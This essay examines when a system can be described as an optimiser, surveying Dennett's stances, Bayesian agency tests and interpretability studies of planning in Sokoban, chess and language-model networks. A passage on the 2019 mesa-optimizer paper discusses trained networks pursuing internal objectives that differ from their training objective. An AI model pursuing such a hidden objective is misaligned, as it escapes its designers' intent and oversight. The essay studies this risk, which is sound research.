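The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed choosing a description by how well it lets us predict what a thing will do. He distinguished three stances. From the physical stance, we use the thing's physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, as we do when we set an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we assume it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. Someone playing against a chess computer will usually do best with the intentional stance, because predicting its moves from its electronics would take far too long.

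On this view, we can describe a lectern as wanting to stay where it is, but doing so is pointless because we could already predict that the lectern would stay there.

Dennett thought the patterns were objective, although his view may look like the one Kagan and colleagues object to, since a description that is useful to one observer may be useless to another. He imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics, including exactly how his fingers would move when he phoned in an order for shares. But they might not notice that he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and that the market would have reacted in the same way. If so, they would have missed something real, even though all their predictions were correct.

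Orseau and colleagues' method for estimating the probability that a system is an agent provides a formula for the gain, which Dennett did not give. The method describes a device directly by the output it gives for each input, and an agent by the goal it pursues, then compares the two descriptions using Bayes' theorem.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simulated creature comes to ten junctions in turn and takes the path towards some food at each. There are two paths at every junction. A device with a randomly chosen response for each junction has a 1 in 1,024 chance of making the same ten choices. For the agent, suppose there are eight possible goals, all equally likely, and that it takes the right path 95 per cent of the time. If only one of the goals fits the ten choices, the chance is

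1/8 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.075

The behaviour is therefore about 77 times as probable under the agent hypothesis as under the other hypothesis. If we first thought the two equally likely, we should now be about 99 per cent confident that the creature is an agent.

For a thermostat, by contrast, an intentional description gains nothing over a simple rule. The device hypothesis is "on below N degrees" and the agent hypothesis is "wants the room at N degrees", with 40 possible values of N in each case. Both fit ten correct responses, but the agent hypothesis does slightly worse because it allows for mistakes. After a hundred correct responses, the device hypothesis makes the behaviour about 170 times as probable as the agent hypothesis does. This doesn't count against the claim that the thermostat regulates the room, since the rule describes how it does so.

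But the result depends on which devices we consider. If we had described the thermostat's possible rules as a table with a separate random response for each of a hundred temperatures, the comparison would have strongly favoured the agent hypothesis. For the creature, it might favour the device hypothesis if we included a device with the simple rule "turn towards the smell of food". The method makes the comparison precise, but we still have to choose the language in which we measure how simple a rule is.

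Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo set a stricter condition in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022). To interpret a system as an agent, we must assign a belief to each of its internal states, and these beliefs must change as Bayes' theorem requires. Its actions must also be the best ones, given its beliefs and its goal. Suppose a device switches between two positions every time a coin lands tails. We can't interpret one position as certainty that the coin is biased towards heads and the other as certainty that it is biased towards tails, because a Bayesian who is certain of one bias doesn't become certain of the other after a result that was possible under the first.

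Such conditions rule out particular interpretations, but every system may still have one that meets them. *Formalising the Intentional Stance 1*, by Simon McGregor, Virgo and a co-author, proves that in its framework every system, including a rock or a bottle cap, has some interpretation in terms of combined beliefs and goals, though it may be a trivial one. It also proves that such an interpretation can uniquely specify a system if and only if the system is deterministic. Being able to describe something as an agent is therefore not enough to justify attributing optimisation to it. We also need to show that the description helps us explain or predict something that a simpler one doesn't.

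### When a part and the whole both optimise

A part and the whole can both optimise without conflict if their objectives differ, as with the thermostat and its feverish owner. The answer is less clear when they share an objective. For example, one person might say that the thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees, and another that the household does.

We can learn more by switching off the thermostat on a cold evening. If somebody in the household notices the cold and lights a fire, the household was also regulating the temperature, and the thermostat was only its usual means of doing so. If everyone just puts on a jumper and the room cools to 12 degrees, the household kept the room warm only in the sense that it contained a thermostat. It was still true that the household kept the room warm, but this added nothing to the statement that the thermostat did.

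Attributing optimisation to the thermostat and attributing it to the household are two ways of describing overlapping things. Even when both are informative, the room does not contain twice as much optimisation. Similarly, the passenger on the train moves at 1 metre per second in one frame and at 31 in another, and the two speeds should not be added.

The larger description can also be the more useful one. We can predict little about where a colony will go from the threshold at which one particular ant accepts a nest. If we attribute the choice to the colony, we can predict that it will usually move to the darker of two otherwise similar nests. We could in principle get the same prediction by simulating every ant, but, like Dennett's Martians, we might then miss that many different sequences of visits would have led to the same nest.

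Nested attributions conflict only when they imply different results for the same experiment. In an office building, one engineer might say that the thermostat in each room controls the temperature there. Another might say that a central computer does, and that the thermostats only pass on its commands. They can test this by disconnecting the computer and then opening a window. The first engineer is right if the thermostat brings the room back to 20 degrees, and the second is right if the heating stays at its last setting and the room gets cold. If the room recovers only to 18 degrees, the thermostat does part of the regulating, and the engineers need another experiment to find out what the computer adds.

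## Search and planning inside trained AI systems

Engineers who disagree about an office's heating can check a wiring diagram and decide what to disconnect, but nobody has such a diagram for a trained neural network. Training adjusts a huge number of weights until the network's outputs score well, and the programmers don't choose how the network produces those outputs. The network may have learned many rules of thumb. It may also have learned to search, which means working through several possible plans and picking the one that scores best.

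Filan was interested in bottle caps because training might produce a network that searches for something its designers never intended. The designers would need a way to recognise such a network, and a definition of an optimiser that also includes bottle caps and livers wouldn't help them. Hubinger and colleagues had the same worry in 2019 and defined an optimiser by what happens inside it.

### A definition that looks inside

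"Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score highly on an objective function that it explicitly represents. A learned optimiser, which the paper calls a "mesa-optimizer", is a trained model that fits this definition. The training process is also an optimiser, because it searches through possible weights, and its objective can differ from the learned optimiser's.

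Suppose a program learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. It could have learned to look for doors or to look for red things, and it would behave the same way in those mazes in either case. In a later maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it will go to a door if it learned to look for doors and to a red object if it learned to look for red things.

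On AXRP, Filan objected that gradient descent mostly selects networks for their behaviour, so behaviour might be easier to predict than internal structure. Hubinger replied that behaviour in training can't distinguish a network with an internal objective from one with a collection of heuristics, although the two may act very differently in new conditions. A reader of the 2019 paper doubted that knowing the internal objective would give much better predictions, since a program that plans with a model of its surroundings will do badly wherever that model is wrong, whatever the program's objective. A co-author replied that we can foresee this kind of failure only by knowing how the program works inside, which seems right.

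The definition of a learned optimiser distinguishes a network from the process that trained it, but not the parts of the network from one another. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the learned optimiser is the neural network itself, not a "subagent" that has emerged within it. Researchers have to run experiments to find out which part of the network searches.

The definition also excludes controllers that steer without searching, which was Demski's complaint in *Selection vs Control*. A trained network could push hard towards a bad outcome with no search inside it, although it wouldn't do so by explicitly planning to deceive anyone. Demski thought someone might invent a measure of "control power" that gave bottle caps a very low score and thermostats a high one. Until someone does, failing to find a search inside a network shows only that it may not be a learned optimiser in the 2019 sense,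 and it could still be a very effective controller.

### Reading a plan from a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a grid until every box is on a target square. The player can't pull a box, so planning helps avoid mistakes such as pushing a box into a corner, which can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the box-pushing game Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the boxes move. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers, called activations, for every square of an 8-by-8 board.

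To look for a plan, Bush and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a particular fact from the activations. They asked two questions about each square:

- From which direction will the player next step onto it, if ever?
- In which direction will the player next push a box off it, if ever?

A probe given only the 32 activations for one square did far better than one given the contents of that square. Adding the activations of the eight neighbouring squares helped very little, so the network seems to store its predictions about a square in the activations for that square. The probe's answers for the whole board, drawn as arrows, usually trace connected routes from the boxes to the targets. Holding the player still for five steps gave the network fifteen extra runs through its layers, during which the arrows became better predictions of what the player later did.

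A network may contain information that it doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also altered the network's activations. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which a box could. The network normally takes the short route. A probe represents each possible answer with a list of 32 numbers. They added the list for "never" to the activations at the squares on the short route, and the list for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with lists from untrained, random probes.

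| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results with random probes varied greatly, but the trained probes did much better on average in every layer. This is good evidence that the network acts on the plan. No single layer holds the plan, since the experimenters could change the route by intervening on any of the three layers. These interventions changed only the route, and the boxes still ended up on the targets, so we can't tell from the experiment where in the network the objective is, or whether it has a specific location.

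Bush and colleagues require a planner to evaluate its plans as well as form them, but their evidence for evaluation is weaker. In their examples, the decoded arrows first follow an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then switch to a longer one that works.

### Assigning the plan to channels

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used probes to find a plan that predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) looked for the plan in the individual channels of a similar network. Each of a layer's 32 channels is a map of activations, with one number per square of the board.

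They inspected all 96 channels by hand. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will move from there in a certain direction. Of the other 37, eight represent the next move, eight mark objects such as targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

The researchers then erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps, while still letting those channels respond to the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels the network solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 other channels. Because the first group is larger, they also tried 37 path channels chosen at random, and the drop was still 41.3 per cent.

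Another test involved changing the network's activations to make it choose a different move. This worked at least 98.9 per cent of the time in the channels for the next move, compared with 88.1 per cent in the channels for the movements of boxes and the player. The next-move channels only pass on the result of the planning, although this test alone would suggest that the planning happens there. Similarly, someone can fully control a heater by holding down its switch, without affecting the part that compares the room's temperature with the dial.

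The weights that connect the channels reveal how the network builds a plan:

1. Some weights respond to the picture of the board and start short path segments next to boxes and targets.
2. Others extend the segments, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and stop at obstacles.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers. The weights that extend a segment also carry these numbers back along it, which erases a path that leads nowhere.
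4. Where two directions compete on one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested parts of this account by changing the weights. When they cut the connections between the channels for pushing a box down and for pushing it right, two competing routes both stayed active. When they made the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as large, a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

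They conclude that the network is a learned optimiser. The first half of the 2019 definition fits well, because the network builds several routes and keeps one. It is less clear whether the network explicitly represents an objective. In training it lost 0.1 points for every step, so if it stored a score for each route, that score should fall as the route gets longer, but the activations in the path channels show no such pattern. The network tends to choose short routes because they usually join up first and then suppress their rivals. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The slime mould in the maze also settles on the shortest route, although no tube measures a route's length. The targets do set off the network's search, and we could call that an explicit objective, but the definition doesn't specify how explicit an objective has to be.

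We can still attribute the planning to the path channels together with the weights that extend, erase and compare paths. The channels do nothing on their own, like the variable x in the program that computes a square root. But this part of the network includes more than half of its channels and spans all three layers, so it is nothing like a separate planning module. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) describes newer Sokoban networks in which each layer consists of eight modules in a ring. The experimenters varied how many other modules each one could read, and the network scored best when every module could read all the others. If planning depends on sharing information this widely, we shouldn't expect to find one module that does it.

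### Look-ahead in a chess network

Earlier evidence came from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a conventional search program uses these suggestions to explore possible continuations. The search program is an optimiser, since engineers wrote it to be one. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search program and asked whether the network also looks ahead when it picks a move in a single pass.

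*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* uses about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. In each, the best first move depends on a follow-up move after the opponent's reply. The researchers ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied its activations for one square into the run on the original board. Copying the square where the follow-up move lands had a large effect in the middle layers. In layer 10, it lowered the odds of the correct first move by an average amount that would take a probability of 50 per cent down to 13 per cent. Leaving aside the altered square and the square where the first move lands, copying the most important other square would lower it only to about 37 per cent.

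The experimenters also found a single connection that carries information from the square of the follow-up to the square of the first move. Setting this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar ones, had an effect almost as large or larger in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could read the follow-up from the network's activations with 92 per cent accuracy.

This is strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it. Jenner and colleagues don't claim it does so in every position, and they chose puzzles where looking ahead was especially likely. Following one good line also differs from comparing several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that the network can look ahead as far as the seventh move and consider more than one branch, but that the importance of future squares depends heavily on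 the type of puzzle.

Finding look-ahead in a network doesn't guarantee that the look-ahead decides the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would have chosen after each of its layers. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output did not. Using the filters that gave 23,601 solved puzzles, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" ones, almost half of which ended in checkmate.

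The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. The activations contained the future moves, and interfering with this information still made the right first move less likely. But the last layers shifted the network's move choices towards safe play, and in 68.3 per cent of cases the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations to counteract this shift, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

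So the look-ahead can find a checkmate that the network as a whole doesn't play. In these positions, we should attribute the solution to the look-ahead and the final choice to its interaction with the later layers. In 97.0 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network's estimate of who was winning was more favourable after the right move than after the move it chose. A search program that compared just those two positions would therefore nearly always have chosen the right move.

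### Gradient descent inside a prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can do this by running gradient descent internally. If so, they would contain an optimiser that learns from the prompt.

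The argument is easy to follow for a very small task. Suppose the prompt contains two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and asks for the output that goes with 3. A model that predicts w × input, starting with w = 0, can improve w by one step of gradient descent on half the sum of its squared errors. With a step size of 0.2, the new value is

w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2

and the prediction for 3 is 6. A simplified attention layer, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its prompt, can get the same answer without storing w. It multiplies each example's output by the product of that example's input and the new input, then adds up the results:

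0.2 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 6

Von Oswald and colleagues found that small transformers trained on such regression tasks closely matched this calculation. Later work suggested that the conclusion applies less widely. Deqing Fu and colleagues argued that transformers trained on linear regression behave more like Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the error and needs fewer steps. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues objected that the weights in the theoretical constructions don't resemble those of real language models, and found that in-context learning and gradient descent respond differently to the order of the examples.

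Even the small model is a doubtful case under the 2019 definition. In the calculation above, the layer improves an implicit w once, without comparing several values or computing the squared error it reduces. It is closer to the program that minimises (x − 3)² by solving an equation. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that regression inside a prompt might count as optimisation, but say it isn't the behaviour of an agent.

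### Rhymes chosen in advance

Researchers have looked for plans in larger language models by asking them to write rhymes. Given a line that ends with "grab it", a model could improvise the next line word by word and look for a rhyme at the end, or it could choose "rabbit" first and write a line that leads there. As *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented both "rabbit" and "habit" in advance. When they suppressed the activations for "rabbit", the model wrote something else.

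Later experiments suggest that models vary a great deal in how much they plan ahead. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In the models that planned, activations for a coming word such as "accountant" caused the model to write "an" rather than "a" before it. This ability grew with model size. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

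Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that a probe could read the coming rhyme from activations at the end of the first line in models from three families. They then replaced those activations and found that only Gemma-3-27B used this information. In that model, five attention heads, small components that move information between words, accounted for about 90 per cent of the effect. The other models relied on the rhyming word in the first line throughout. Someone with only the probe's results would have attributed a plan to all of them.

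A powerful probe can also do some of the planning itself. If it predicts a plan one step at a time and can use its earlier predictions, it may compute the later steps from them instead of reading those steps from the model. Arghal and colleagues therefore designed a probe that simultaneously predicts every step of a language model's route through a grid. This makes it more likely that the plan it reads is the model's own.

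Choosing a rhyme is a modest kind of planning, and none of these results shows a language model scoring options against an explicit objective. But a model can also search in the text it writes before answering, by trying an approach, finding a mistake and starting again. That search depends on the text as well as the network.

### A sampler and a checker

Many AI systems also search by combining a model with other programs. The simplest version asks a model for several answers and uses a checker to pick one that works. Suppose each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, and the checker never makes a mistake. The chance that at least one of 20 answers is right is

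1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

so the system succeeds 88 per cent of the time. Without the checker, someone would have to pick an answer blindly and would be right 10 per cent of the time. Without the model, there would be nothing to check.

The model generates the options and the checker evaluates them, so neither carries out selection by itself. The smallest part of the system that selects is the model, the checker and the few lines of code that keep the answer that passed. We can also say more about what each contributes:

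| Change to the system | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Model is right 1 per cent of the time | 18% |
| Checker also passes a tenth of the wrong answers | 52% |
| Only one answer | 10% |

The third row assumes that the system returns the first answer that passes. A better model or checker would raise the chance of success, so these figures don't single out either as the optimiser. Changing the target shows how their roles differ. Suppose the answers are computer programs, and we replace the checker with one that accepts only working programs under fifty lines long. The system will now find short programs, if the model ever writes any, even though the model hasn't changed. The checker therefore sets the objective, much as the dial does on a thermostat. A model with its own objectives would complicate this, because it might never produce some answers the checker would accept.

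### What AlphaEvolve loses without its parts

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses a more elaborate version of this arrangement to improve computer programs. A user supplies an initial program and an evaluator that runs and scores programs. Language models propose changes, the evaluator scores the results, and a database keeps promising programs. Later prompts include some of these programs so the models can build on them. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method known before, which applies an algorithm from 1969 twice, needs 49.

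DeepMind's researchers tested the system's parts by ablation, which means removing or weakening one part at a time. They used two kinds of problem. One was finding faster ways to multiply matrices, and the other was finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one in spaces with many dimensions. Three of their ablations bear directly on attribution:

- **No evolution.** The language models received the same first program every time, so they couldn't build on earlier improvements.
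- **No context.** The prompts left out the additional information about the problem.
- **Small model only.** The system used only its smaller language model, without the stronger one.

Each change made the results clearly worse. In the first ablation, the version without evolution still proposes many programs and scores them, but it cannot accumulate improvements. The drop in performance therefore doesn't show that evolution alone does the optimising.

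Keeping each improvement can make a search much more likely to succeed. Suppose a good program needs three improvements, and each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of making any one of them. If a single attempt has to make all three, its chance of success is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that at least one of 60 attempts succeeds is about 6 per cent. If the system, with the same model and checker, keeps each improvement and starts the next attempt from there, its chance of making all three within 60 attempts is about 95 per cent.

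The other two ablations show that the quality of the proposals also matters. A stronger model with better information needs fewer attempts, so some of the work that evolution would otherwise do by trial and error happens inside the model. Ablating the whole model can't show how much of that work is search and how much is knowledge from training, which is the same question the Sokoban and chess experiments tried to answer.

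An ablation tests what happens when a part is removed, so a large drop in performance doesn't show that the part was an optimiser. The ablations do show that no single component, including the stronger model and the database, achieves the full result alone.

These ablations kept the evaluator. Removing it would stop the system from telling good programs from bad ones, but replacing it would be more informative. If the new evaluator rewarded low memory use, the same models and database should start to produce programs that use less memory. If they kept producing fast programs that used just as much memory, we would have to look for the objective elsewhere, perhaps in the prompt or the language models.
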